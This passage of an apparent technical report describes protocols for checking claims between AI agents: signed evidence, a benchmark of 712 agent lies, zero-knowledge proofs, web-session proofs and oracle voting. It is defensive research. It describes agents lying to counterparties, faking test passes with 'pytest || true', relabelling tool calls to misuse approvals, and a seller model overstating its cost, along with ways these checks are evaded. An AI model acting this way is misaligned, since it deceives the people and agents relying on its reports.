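|---|---|---|
| $120 refund with Alice's approval | Accept | The records establish the approval |
| The same, plus "the tests passed" without evidence | Accept-unproven | B has only A's word for the tests |
| $120 refund with one altered hash in the evidence | Reject | The record does not match its hash |
| $500 refund with Alice's approval | Reject | Alice's limit was $200 |

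The middle verdict separates unproven claims from false ones, so a seller that has no evidence yet can still open a negotiation. But if the buyer's software discards the label and passes the text to a language model, an unproven claim looks like any other sentence.

For the tests, "proven" means only that a particular command ran and reported success. The command "pytest || true" reports success even when every test fails, so PCM rejects any claim that cites it. But A may have written settings that make an acceptable command skip the tests that matter, and PCM cannot detect this.

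### Approvals that can only narrow

Agents can easily misuse evidence of an approval because they choose the names of their own tool calls. A could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file, get Alice to approve it, and show B a genuine record of her approval. An early draft of PCM accepted such a record as evidence. B now needs three linked records: the tool call that the signer considered, the signer's request to Alice, and her answer.

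A receiver can accept even these records as support for the wrong request. In the first round of testing, a receiver accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 refund. Ghosh added an option that makes the receiver compare the approval with the request it received.

For permissions that last longer than one request, PCM uses grants. Alice's grant allows refunds of at most $200 on order 81 for one hour. Only a person on the signer's list of approvers can create such a grant, and nobody can approve a request from their own agent. If the grant allows delegation, A can pass part of it to another agent with a limit of, say, $150. It cannot raise the limit, drop the restriction to order 81 or extend the hour. If S₀ is the set of requests that Alice approved and Sₖ the set that remains after k delegations, then

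Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

The signer checks this at each delegation, and B checks the whole chain again. The rule is deliberately crude so that every verifier can apply it with a simple table and get the same answer. For example, if Alice's grant requires the order number to equal 81, a delegated grant requiring "at least 81 and at most 81" fails, even though it means the same thing.

Alice cannot withdraw a grant once she has made it. It lapses when it expires, after 24 hours at most.

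### The benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were lies. The messages came from real test runs, web requests, file writes and recorded approvals, and Ghosh labelled them by what had happened rather than by any verifier's verdict. The lies included claims about events that never took place, failed tests reported as passed, records from another agent's session, replayed messages and approvals with widened scope. To compare PCM with existing protocols, Ghosh modelled the checks that six of them allow.

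| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| The signature on the Agent Card (A2A 1.0) | 712 |
| A signed envelope (Fetch.ai's uAgents) | 702 |
| A signed web request, with replay checks (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Proof that the records are in a trusted log (SCITT receipts) | 550 |
| A payment mandate (Verifiable Intent) | 509 |
| A payment mandate (AP2) | 504 |
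| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 |
| Everything in PCM | 10 |

Checking the sender's identity hardly helped, because the sender was the one lying. SCITT, a standard for logging statements about supply chains, catches forged records but has no rule for checking whether a genuine record supports the claim it is cited for. A seller could therefore cite a genuine record of one battery test as evidence about another. The mandates caught most of the lies about authority but none of the 450 lies about tests, servers and files.

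Of the 702 lies that PCM did not accept, it rejected 626 and marked 76 "accept-unproven". A careless receiver that acted on those 76 as well as the accepted messages would have believed 86 lies, or 12%. PCM also rejected two of 83 honest messages because a server had answered "page not found", which PCM records as a failed connection. It marked another twelve honest messages as unproven because their approvals lacked the option that ties them to the request.

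Agents that want to share a fact may examine the same evidence and still reach different verdicts. Two separately written programs for checking Proof-Carrying Messages agreed on all 926 messages, but on an earlier version of the data they had disagreed about five that contained a number too large for one program to read. Different software had also interpreted the same web address, written with a leading zero, as pointing to different computers, which let a sender "prove" contact with a machine it had never reached. Ghosh fixed both faults by rejecting ambiguous text.

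Ghosh designed the protocol, its reference software and the benchmark. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then repaired the protocol, added messages to exercise the repairs and ran the test again. The figure of ten therefore covers only attacks Ghosh had already thought of, and an attacker would look for others. PCM also missed two of the four targets Ghosh set beforehand. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest, well-supported claims, and PCM proved 97.4%.

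The comparison with other protocols deserves even more caution. Ghosh wrote the six models from published specifications, after seeing PCM's results, and did not run the protocols' own software. Plain A2A accepted every lie by definition, because its receiver checks nothing. Payment mandates were never meant to verify software tests, so their totals depend on how many lies about tests the benchmark contains. Some choices favoured the competitors, though. For example, AP2's model rejected 63 lies only because the data lacked certain values, and Ghosh's best estimate for a faithful version is 553 accepted lies, not 504.

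The benchmark supports the narrower conclusion that, to catch a false claim, the receiver needs a rule that ties the claim to a record made by someone other than the sender. The modelled protocols had no such rule for most of what agents assert.

### Stale evidence

All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on genuine records. In five, a set of tests had passed, then someone changed the code and the tests failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. PCM's claims mean only that something happened, so the ten were true in PCM's terms.

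Suppose batch 81 passes on Monday and fails a retest on Wednesday. On Thursday the selling agent writes a new message, with today's date and a fresh one-time number, and attaches Monday's record. Replay protection does not help, because the message is new. The buyer sees a valid proof of a real test.

The buyer can refuse old evidence. Ghosh suggests judging a claim's age by its oldest record, since a sender can always add newer ones. A buyer that knows when the cells last changed hands could also require a test done after that date. Files allow a complete check, because the receiver can hash its copy and compare the result with the record, but there is no equivalent check for ten thousand battery cells.

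Ghosh proposes that a later version send every record from the claimed event up to the present, linked so that the sender cannot omit one. A later failure would then be visible, and each record would take about one kilobyte. But the records would cover only one session of one agent. If the manufacturer orders the retest through a different agent, the failure will not appear.

PCM also does not stop a seller from repeating a test and showing only the pass, because the buyer never sees the log that records the failures.

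### If the seller's company runs the signer

PCM's security proofs assume an honest signer. In the battery sale, the manufacturer would normally run both the signer and its selling agent. Whether this matters depends on who is lying.

If the agent's developer trained it to mislead and the manufacturer does not know, PCM works well. The developer cannot reach the manufacturer's signer, so the agent's false claims come out as unproven or failed. The same holds if an outsider has taken over the agent with hidden instructions. But if the manufacturer itself wants to deceive, PCM gives the buyer almost no protection. Ghosh acknowledges that whoever holds the log's key can sign messages as any agent, create approvals in anyone's name and sign a checkpoint over invented records. Anyone who steals the key gains the same powers. The manufacturer also decides who is on the list of approvers, and "Alice"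 could be an account that a program controls.

If an outside company ran the signer and the executor, the manufacturer could no longer invent records unless it colluded with that company. But the manufacturer would have to send its agent's tool calls through the outside company, which would learn a good deal about its business. The buyer would have to accept the outside company's key in advance. It would also have to accept that company's choice of executors, because PCM does not yet let a buyer specify which executor it trusts for which kind of claim.

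Even then, the records may not cover the fact the buyer cares about. The first version of PCM recognises four kinds of claim: a software test passed, a person approved something, an agent reached a server, or an agent wrote a file. With honest services, the selling agent could prove that it connected to the laboratory and saved a particular file, but not that the file came from the laboratory or that the test result in it was true. A report signed by the laboratory itself would be better evidence, and the buyer could check it without relying on the manufacturer's signer.

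### What witnesses add

PCM's log can also use witnesses, independent services that add their signatures to checkpoints. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it saw and signs a new one only if the new log still contains the old log unchanged. A buyer can require signatures from several witnesses.

Suppose the manufacturer keeps two versions of its log, showing the buyer one in which batch 81 passed and an insurer one in which it failed. An honest witness that has signed one version will not sign the other. The manufacturer also cannot insert a pass into last month's records after the buyer asks for one, because that would change a root the witness has already signed.

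Witnesses check that a log is consistent, not that its records are true. If the manufacturer records "passed" on the day of a failed test and never changes the entry, every witness will sign. Witnesses do make the manufacturer commit to one account early, which makes lying riskier if the facts may come out later. They sign only the checkpoints, not PCM's messages and grants, so a thief who has the log's key can still forge those. Witnesses that the manufacturer owns add no protection.

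### When a task passes between companies

The agent that answers the buyer often did not do the work. The selling agent may have handed the question about batch 81 to a laboratory's agent, which handed part of it to a contractor's. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, from August 2026, describes a scheme meant to show afterwards which company released an answer and whether each company authorized the handoff to the next. The paper calls these companies deployers, which correspond to operators in this report. The scheme relies on each operator's runtime to sign what its agent releases.

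The paper compares three ways of recording a delegation. In two of them, only the company that receives the task signs the link, and in the third, both companies sign it. If only the receiving company signs, someone who steals the laboratory's key can create a record in which the manufacturer commissioned a test it never asked for. This forgery fails when both companies must sign, because the manufacturer's signature is missing.

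In simulated attacks on the structure of the chains, the verifier rejected all 27,000 altered versions. The paper presents this result as a check that the software follows its own rules, not as a measure of security. The extra signature added little time. Over 30 tasks in which one agent called another, which then used a tool and a small language model, the full exchange averaged 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without any evidence. The simpler one-signature version averaged 826, so differences of this size are partly noise. The more serious drawback is that the company handing over the task must be online to sign, and the delegation fails if it does not answer.

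The scheme helps a buyer that trusts at least one of the companies at a link. A manufacturer cannot pretend that a well-known laboratory did the work, since it lacks the laboratory's key. But if the two companies collude, they can create any link they like. A company can also rewrite the part of the chain that lies entirely within its own systems. An operator that controls its own runtime can have it sign a false result. The buyer is then no better protected than it was with the manufacturer's own signer, except that it has signed proof of who made the claim.

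### How long signed records stay good evidence

A home battery may sit in a garage for ten years or more. If the battery catches fire in 2034, the buyer will want to show what the seller claimed in 2026. The signature on that claim will be useful only if nobody can forge such signatures by then.

Widely used hash functions have failed before. In 2004 researchers found two different inputs with the same MD5 hash, and in 2017 others did the same for SHA-1, which had replaced MD5 in many systems. Neither attack extends to SHA-256.

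Quantum computers pose a separate threat to signatures. A sufficiently large one, running an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, could calculate the private key from the public key for the two most common families of signature, RSA and elliptic-curve. PCM uses elliptic-curve signatures. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first post-quantum standards, for methods designed to withstand such computers.

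If a signature scheme is weakened, the agents can switch to a better one for new messages, but that doesn't protect old records. A forger who can produce signatures from an old key can also put a 2026 date on them, and the forged claim would look exactly like a genuine one. An honest buyer could no longer prove that the seller had vouched for batch 81, and a dishonest seller could dismiss its own signed statement as a forgery. Theft of a key has a similar effect. After a leak, Ghosh advises no longer accepting the key, which invalidates everything it ever signed, and treating any message accepted since the leak as unverified.

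The remedy is to show that the record existed before forgery became possible. The buyer's own copy may satisfy the buyer, but a court would want something the buyer could not have made later. A Merkle log makes this fairly easy. If an independent witness signs the log's current root with a newer signature scheme while the old one is still sound, that single signature protects every record under that root. The hash function must also remain secure, since anyone who could find two records with the same hash could swap one for the other.

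PCM has a partial version of this. A log can require each checkpoint to carry a second signature made with SLH-DSA, a US post-quantum standard. Messages and grants still carry only the older kind of signature, Ed25519. However, PCM's reference software also records every message and grant it signs in the log, so a later checkpoint with both signatures can show that the seller's claim about batch 81 existed when the checkpoint was signed, even if Ed25519 has failed since. A buyer with a ten-year warranty to enforce can therefore ask for that checkpoint at the time of sale and keep it with the message.

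## Zero-knowledge proofs between agents and the origin of the data

The evidence in a Proof-Carrying Message either shows the buyer a detail or hides it. Sometimes the buyer only needs to know a fact about a number, such as whether it is below a limit, and the seller has good reason to keep the number itself private. The seller can then use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that fact without revealing anything else. It is much harder to show that the hidden number is the right one.

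### The Proof Gateway

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, from August 2026, describes a working system called the Zero-Knowledge Proof Gateway. In its main example, a trading agent prepares an order for a private client, and a risk agent must confirm that the order is within the client's limit of $10 million. The amount is personal data under European law, and the risk agent doesn't need to know it. The risk agent can't rely on a report from the trading agent that it checked the limit, because anyone who had slipped instructions into the trading agent's inputs could make that report false.

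1. The firm's governance team writes the rule "at most $10 million" and signs it.
2. The gateway, an ordinary program that contains no language model, issues a request. It includes a fresh one-time number, the order's reference, the names of both agents and the version of the rule.
3. A program beside the trading agent's data fetches the amount, commits to it and computes a proof for this request.
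4. The gateway checks the proof and logs the result. The risk agent learns that the order is allowed, but not that it is for $7.35 million.

The proving agent is not allowed to write the rule, because it could then cheat without forging anything. If its order were for $12.5 million, for example, it could register a limit of $21 million and give a valid proof that the order was below the limit. The gateway therefore accepts only rules signed by the governance team, and checks the signature again whenever it reads a rule.

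### The arithmetic with small numbers

A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. To commit to an amount v, the prover picks a random number r and computes

C = gᵛ × hʳ,

where g and h are public. Real systems do the equivalent on an elliptic curve, with numbers of more than seventy digits. The example here uses g = 2 and h = 3 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 and 3 then repeat after eleven steps, so the exponents count modulo 11.

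Suppose the amount is 3, the cap is 5 and the prover picks r = 4. It sends

C = 2³ × 3⁴ = 648 ≡ 4 (mod 23).

The 4 does not reveal the amount, since every possible amount produces 4 for some choice of r. For example, an amount of 0 produces 4 when r = 3. With numbers this small, the prover could find another amount and r that produce 4 and later claim that amount instead, but with full-size numbers this is infeasible.

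The verifier now computes a commitment to the difference between the cap and the amount. Dividing two commitments subtracts the numbers inside them, so

D = 2⁵ / C = 32 / 4 = 8.

D commits to 5 − 3 = 2, but the verifier cannot see the 2. The verifier calculated D from the public cap, so the prover cannot substitute a different value.

The prover still has to show that the difference is not negative. Modulo 11, −1 is the same as 10, so the prover shows instead that the difference fits into three binary digits and therefore lies between 0 and 7. Here the digits are 010. The prover commits to each digit separately, sending 12 for the ones, 18 for the twos and 6 for the fours, and the verifier checks that they recombine:

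12¹ × 18² × 6⁴ ≡ 8 (mod 23).

Each of the three commitments must also contain a 0 or a 1. If the twos digit is 1, then 18/2 = 9 is a pure power of 3, and the prover knows the exponent, which is 2. It can prove this without revealing the exponent. It picks a secret number, say 3, and sends 3³ ≡ 4. It then receives a challenge, say 5, and answers with 3 + 5 × 2 = 13 ≡ 2 (mod 11). The verifier checks that

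3² ≡ 4 × 9⁵ (mod 23),

and both sides are 9. A prover that did not know the exponent could prepare an answer to one challenge it had guessed, but not to the others. In the full protocol, the prover answers for both "the digit is 0" and "the digit is 1", and fakes the false one by fixing its challenge in advance. The two challenges must add up to a total that the prover does not control, so it can fake only one, and the verifier cannot tell which.

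An order of 6 would leave a difference of −1, which is the same as 10 and does not fit into three digits. But an order of 10 would leave −5, which is the same as 6 and does fit. The prover must therefore also show that the amount itself is between 0 and 7, so every cap check needs two range proofs.

The one-time number keeps anyone from reusing a proof because the challenge depends on it. The prover computes the challenge by hashing the commitments together with the gateway's whole request, instead of receiving it live from a verifier. If somebody presents the proof with a different one-time number, order or version of the rule, the challenge changes and the old answers no longer fit.

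### Costs, tests and setting

The gateway's faster version uses Bulletproofs, a published method that compresses the digit-by-digit proof. For one 32-bit range, on a single virtual processor core, making the 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0 milliseconds. The uncompressed method took about 750 milliseconds for each step and produced a 28-kilobyte proof. A cap check involves two ranges, so it should take roughly twice as long as the Bulletproofs times above, but both ranges fit into one proof that is only slightly larger. The delay is still negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to reply.

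The system withstood all eleven experimental attacks, which included altered proofs, replays, unsigned rules and an edited log entry. One attack made 2,000 random attempts at forgery, which tests the software but is little evidence of how the system would fare against a skilled attacker. The security of the proofs depends on the mathematics behind them. The gateway also has to reject any order without a proof, since an agent that can reach the exchange by another route can place orders without proving anything.

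The system is mainly meant for agents within one organisation, which can all accept the same gateway and governance team. The paper does not address the identity and legal questions between companies. In the battery sale, the buyer could write the rule, issue the one-time number and run the check on its own machines, because checking a proof requires no secrets. The two companies would not need a shared gateway, but they would still need to agree on what the committed number must be a record of.

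### The source-integrity gap

A trading agent with an order for $12.5 million can commit to $7.35 million and still produce a valid proof, because the proof ties the statement only to the committed number, not to the order. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* calls the missing link between the number and the order "source integrity" and describes its absence as a more serious limitation than the resources that proofs require.

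The failed sale between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 shows that a proof may add little. The seller had overstated its cost to refuse an offer of 25. With a proof system, it could have committed to a false cost of 30 and proved that the committed number was above 25. The proof would have been valid, but the buyer still would not have known the seller's real cost.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* recommends placing the prover at the source, for example beside the order database, and having the source sign the commitment. The agent never handles the amount, so hidden instructions cannot make it substitute another. Alternatively, the source can give the agent the amount with a signature that covers the amount and the random number in the commitment. The agent can then leak the amount but cannot change it. The paper says this arrangement requires no changes to the source system,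 which seems optimistic, since few databases sign what they return.

Both remedies work only if the source's owner is honest. That assumption is reasonable inside a trading firm that wants to enforce its own limits, but in the battery sale the source would have to be an independent laboratory rather than the manufacturer.

The paper's most ambitious remedy is to run the prover inside protected hardware, which issues an attestation (a signed report of the program it is running). The report includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and the one-time number, and the proof's challenge depends on a hash of the report. This prevents anyone from combining a genuine report with somebody else's proof. The governance team also signs the fingerprint of the only program allowed to make the proof.

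So far this has run only against a mock attestation authority, whose secret key anyone can derive. The tests show that the parts work together, but they provide no evidence of security. The overhead on real hardware is also unknown.

Even real hardware would certify only the program, not the data it receives. Amazon's protected environments have no network connection of their own, so all data reaches them through a host computer that may be hostile. The paper proposes opening an encrypted connection to the data source from inside the protected environment and building the source's identity into the certified program. The host could then delay the data but not alter it.

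### Proving what a website sent

Many sources will neither sign their data nor install a prover. Suppose the laboratory offers only a customer portal, where the selling agent can log in and read "batch 81: passed". A screenshot would be worthless as proof because anyone can edit one. A recording of the encrypted connection would also fail as proof. TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, gives the visitor and the website the same secret keys for authenticating data, so the visitor can produce a valid-looking record of text the website never sent.

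Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, closed this loophole by bringing the verifier into the connection while it is running. TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, works in a similar way:

1. The selling agent and the verifier open the connection to the portal together. Each holds only part of the session key, so the agent cannot forge the reply. To the portal, this looks like an ordinary visit.
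2. The agent receives the encrypted reply and commits to it.
3. The agent reveals the line about batch 81 and proves that it belongs to the reply. Its password and the results for other batches stay hidden.

TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a buyer that acts as the verifier does not have to trust anyone about what the website sent. But the proof convinces only the buyer. An insurer who sees it a month later cannot rule out that the buyer and seller invented the session together, and nobody can add a witness after the connection has closed.

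To convince outsiders, the agents need a notary, a third party that acts as the verifier and signs the result. The notary sees neither the text nor which website the agent visited, but it could conspire with the seller and sign a record of a session that never took place. The insurer can make this harder by demanding signatures from several independent notaries, though it must still trust them. When two agents are negotiating live, it is simpler for the buyer to act as the verifier itself.

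These proofs are slower than the gateway's. In TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), a run took 4.0 seconds over a fibre connection and 14.9 seconds over cable. A newer proxy mode, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic, takes less than two seconds. However, according to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an attacker who can divert the verifier's connection to an impostor's server can fool the verifier.

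Some services give up part of the cryptography for speed. Peer, which exchanges ordinary money for cryptocurrency, moved its payment checks into Amazon's protected hardware and cut them from about thirty seconds to under one. In *Where does your trust live?* (2026), TLSNotary accepts that this makes a false confirmation harder to produce, because Peer alone had held the signing key before. But the hardware now decrypts the customer's login, which the older method never revealed to anyone except the bank. TLSNotary admits it is not neutral, and says its own method would have been fast enough.

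*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) used TLSNotary so that outsiders could check that an AI trading agent's decisions came from the declared model and not from the operator. Each decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 when protected hardware relayed the traffic. In tests with five models, the first message usually took 15% to 80% longer than a call without proof. By the 32nd message, the delay had grown to between two and eight times the normal time, because each call resends the conversation. The operator could still choose which decisions to publish or present an old proof as new.

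The website must also be honest, as Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a weather site, where a proof can show that the site reported rain in New York but not that it rained. How far a buyer can rely on the portal depends on who can write to it. If the manufacturer runs the website, the proof shows only that the manufacturer made the claim, which a signature would have shown with less effort. A laboratory's portal is better, unless it also displays documents that customers upload.

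An excerpt from a genuine page can also mislead if the agent chooses it. The word "passed" might come from the entry for batch 80, or from a note explaining the grading scale. Zhang and colleagues call this a context-integrity attack, and prevent it by making the prover show where the excerpt sits in the page's structure.

### The Nikon failure

The manufacturer could try to provide more direct evidence of the test by sending a signed photograph of it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops an open standard for recording where an image came from. A camera that follows the standard signs each photograph with a certified key at the moment of capture. Software can later check which camera signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

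Nikon added this function to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack bypassed it within about a week. Horshack photographed a computer graphic with a second Z6 III that had no signing key, then moved the memory card to the camera that had one. That camera can combine an image from the card with a new exposure. Horshack left the lens cap on, so the new exposure was black and the combined picture looked the same as the old one. The camera signed it, and the official online checking tool accepted the signature.

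Horshack later used a picture he had generated instead of a photograph. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he converted the picture, of a pug flying an aeroplane, to Nikon's own file format and got the camera to sign an exact copy, without breaking the cryptography or stealing the key. The camera's ordinary software loaded the outside image and treated it like one from the sensor.

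Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. But cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing images as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud. The common verification tools also did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they kept accepting the fakes. A buying agent that relies on signed images or instrument readings has to check for revoked certificates itself.

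Even if the software were fixed, a signed photograph would not prove what it appears to show. A camera that works perfectly will sign a picture of a staged test, or of good cells falsely labeled "batch 81".

### A perfect proof from a rigged instrument

Suppose the buyer requires that no cell exceed 60 °C in an overcharge test, but somebody at the laboratory has adjusted the temperature probe to read 20 degrees too low. A cell from batch 81 reaches 75 °C and the instrument records 55. The laboratory signs a commitment to 55, and the selling agent proves that 60 − 55 is not negative. The proof is correct, the signature is genuine and the record is unaltered, even though the cell is dangerous and exceeded the buyer's limit by 15 degrees.

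| Where the falsehood enters | What can expose or prevent it |
|---|---|
| The selling agent changes the result | The laboratory's signature on the commitment, or a TLSNotary-style proof from its portal |
| Somebody alters the proving program | Hardware attestation, once it runs on real hardware |
| Somebody edits the laboratory's database | Readings that the instrument signed when it took them |
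| Somebody loads another cell's reading into the instrument | An instrument that refuses to sign imported data |
| The probe reads too low, or the cells are not from batch 81 | None of these methods |

Zero-knowledge proofs can even make this kind of fraud harder to notice. An engineer who saw the full temperature curve might notice that it was oddly smooth or identical to last month's, but the range proof hides the curve and confirms only that the peak was below 60. The buyer could ask the laboratory to open the commitment to an independent auditor, who would see the readings without passing them on to the buyer.

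The buyer could also include a few cells that it knows will overheat in the laboratory's next test, without saying which they are. If they pass, the instrument or the laboratory is at fault. Or, while the payment is in escrow, the buyer can have its own laboratory test a random sample of the delivered cells. If 5% of the cells are dangerous, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Rare defects are much more expensive to find, because the test destroys the cells. If only ten cells in a batch of ten thousand are dangerous, the buyer would have to destroy about 2,600 for the same chance of finding one.

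## The UMA oracle: settling disputed events by bonds and votes

A temperature probe produces a reading that somebody can sign, even if the probe is badly adjusted, but some facts have no such record. Suppose the contract for batch 81 entitles the buyer to a refund if the cells cause "a serious safety incident" within a year. In March, a storage unit fills a garage with smoke but does not catch fire. The fire service's report, the owner's photographs and the manufacturer's inspection may all be genuine and still not settle whether the incident was serious, so somebody has to judge.

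Prediction markets often face this problem. On Polymarket, one of the largest, people trade claims that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, hold the money. These programs cannot observe the world, so they need an oracle, a service that reports outside facts. For questions about whether a price rose or fell, Polymarket uses a fixed calculation on a price feed. For most other events it uses UMA, an "optimistic" oracle, which accepts any answer that nobody challenges and puts contested answers to a vote. Two agents could write the same procedure into a refund clause.

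### From proposal to vote

On the terms that Polymarket and UMA currently publish, the refund question would go through these steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer, such as "no serious incident", and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer. If nobody does, it becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A disputer posts a bond of the same size. On Polymarket, the first dispute only leads to a second proposal.
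4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, a debate of 24 to 48 hours begins, in which people post evidence in UMA's chat channels.
5. The question then goes to people who have staked UMA's token, meaning that they have locked it up as a deposit. They have 24 hours to submit a hash of their vote and another 24 to reveal the vote itself, so nobody can copy a vote in the first stage. An answer wins if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it.
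6. Holders who voted for another answer, or did not vote, lose a small part of their stake to the majority. UMA's *DVM 2.0* puts the loss at 0.1% per vote.

A disputed question takes four to six days in all. If no answer reaches 65%, the vote moves to the next round.

According to UMA, a successful disputer receives half of the proposer's bond, here $375, and an unsuccessful one loses its own $750 bond. Disputing pays on average only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of winning, unless they also stand to gain money from the outcome elsewhere. An answer can therefore go undisputed even if everyone who noticed it thought it was 60% likely to be wrong.

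Disputes are rare, at about 1% of proposals on Polymarket. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals up to November 2025. Many disputes concern timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that 54% of 3,323 decisions by UMA's voters were "too early", meaning that the proposer had answered before the rules allowed.

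The reliability of an unchallenged answer depends on who is watching during those two hours. Many traders watch a market on an election, but hardly anyone would watch a question about one garage. UMA also limits itself to events with public evidence that voters can check, which rules out questions that depend on a confidential laboratory report.

### The minerals deal and the suit

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trades, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "yes" too early and someone else challenged it. Liu and colleagues recount that the vote upheld "yes" even though the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* dates the final result to 25 March, days before the deadline. ForkLog,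 citing the journalist Colin Wu, reports that one large holder cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the votes, through three accounts. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*, Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

A quarter of the votes is well short of the 65% threshold, so other holders must have supplied at least another 40 percentage points. Some of them may have bet on "yes" themselves. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, suggests that voters may also be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has visibly backed a wrong answer.

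The second dispute involved far more money. A market that opened on 22 May 2025 let users bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. At a NATO summit in late June he wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, and 404 Media reported that more than $160 million depended on whether this counted. The market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July, then to "no" after a dispute. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that users alleged manipulation after both results, and that UMA had already decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

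The minerals vote contradicted the public record. The suit dispute was about the meaning of a word, so no record could have contradicted that vote, and it is hard to say what a corrupt result would be.

A few people can decide such questions. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, which is enough to pass any answer. The true concentration may be higher, since one person can own several wallets, as the minerals case suggests.

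### Rule changes and the position in late 2026

In August 2025, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2025) audited a new "managed" version of the oracle, and Polymarket began using it that month. The managed version can restrict proposals to a list of approved addresses. Polymarket still states on its own page that anyone can propose. Nechepurenko points out the conflict but could not establish when the restriction had applied. In November 2025, five addresses made 71% of the 27,378 proposals on the managed oracle. Of the first proposals that had settled, 99.9% matched the final result.

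A later version, also audited by OpenZeppelin, has an approved account settle undisputed answers but still sends disputes to the token holders. Restricting who can propose answers might have prevented the premature "yes" in the minerals market, but it doesn't stop a few large holders from deciding a vote. UMA's documentation still lists the 65% threshold and the 0.1% penalty.

Disputes over wording have continued. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. In early December, a market on activity in wallets attributed to Bitcoin's creator went into final review after two "yes" proposals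 were challenged, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

UMA encourages people to write bots that propose and dispute answers, so AI systems can take part in the early stages. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) argues for also using language models as a middle layer that interprets the rules and passes truly ambiguous cases to people. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) studies models as aids in UMA's own disputes. Token holders still cast the deciding votes, but nothing prevents them from asking a model how to vote, which Liu and colleagues estimate costs around 20 cents per question. If most voters ask the same few models, a voter's best guess about how the others will vote is whatever those models answer.

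### Voting for the expected answer

UMA's vote follows an idea that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called the SchellingCoin. The economist Thomas Schelling had observed that people who cannot communicate often manage to choose the same thing, because each picks what the others are likely to pick. *Accord* (2026) gives the basic payoff for a voter with h tokens:

+δh if the vote matches the most common answer, −δh if it does not.

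Suppose δ is 0.1%, so a voter with 10,000 tokens gains or loses 10. The voter is 95% sure the true answer is "no" but thinks "yes" has a 70% chance of winning. Voting "yes" earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 tokens on average, and voting "no" loses 4. The voter's opinion about the truth affects this calculation only as a clue to how others will vote.

When a question is clear, the true answer is a very good clue to how others will vote. Everyone can look up who won a football match and expects others to do the same. In the suit dispute, the decision in May was probably a better guide to the vote than any dictionary definition of "suit". UMA's documentation defines the correct answer as the one that reaches the threshold.

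### The P + epsilon bribe

Buterin also described an attack on this kind of vote. Suppose the smoke in the garage was a serious incident, so the true answer is "yes". Each of 1,000 voters earns P = $100 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. The manufacturer wants "no", so it promises to pay every "no" voter P + ε, here $105, but only if "yes" wins.

| The voter's choice | Most others vote "yes" (true) | Most others vote "no" (false) |
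|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | $100 | $0 |
| "No", without the bribe | $0 | $100 |
| "No", with the bribe | $105 | $100 |

With the bribe on offer, each voter earns more by voting "no", whatever the others do. If every voter reasons this way, "no" wins. The condition for paying the bribe is then not met, so the manufacturer gets the false answer without paying.

The promise works only if the voters believe it. At worst, 499 people vote "no" and lose, and the manufacturer owes them $52,395 in total. It can make the promise credible with a commitment device, such as a blockchain program that holds this sum and pays out automatically. Secret voting does not prevent this scheme, because the voters reveal their votes before the payment is due.

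UMA's small penalties would make such a guarantee cheap. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens, and 7 million of these back the false answer and lose. For each token staked, the losers forfeit 0.001 tokens and miss a reward of about 0.0005 tokens. A briber could compensate them fully with about 10,800 tokens, but would need to buy 13 million to win the vote outright.

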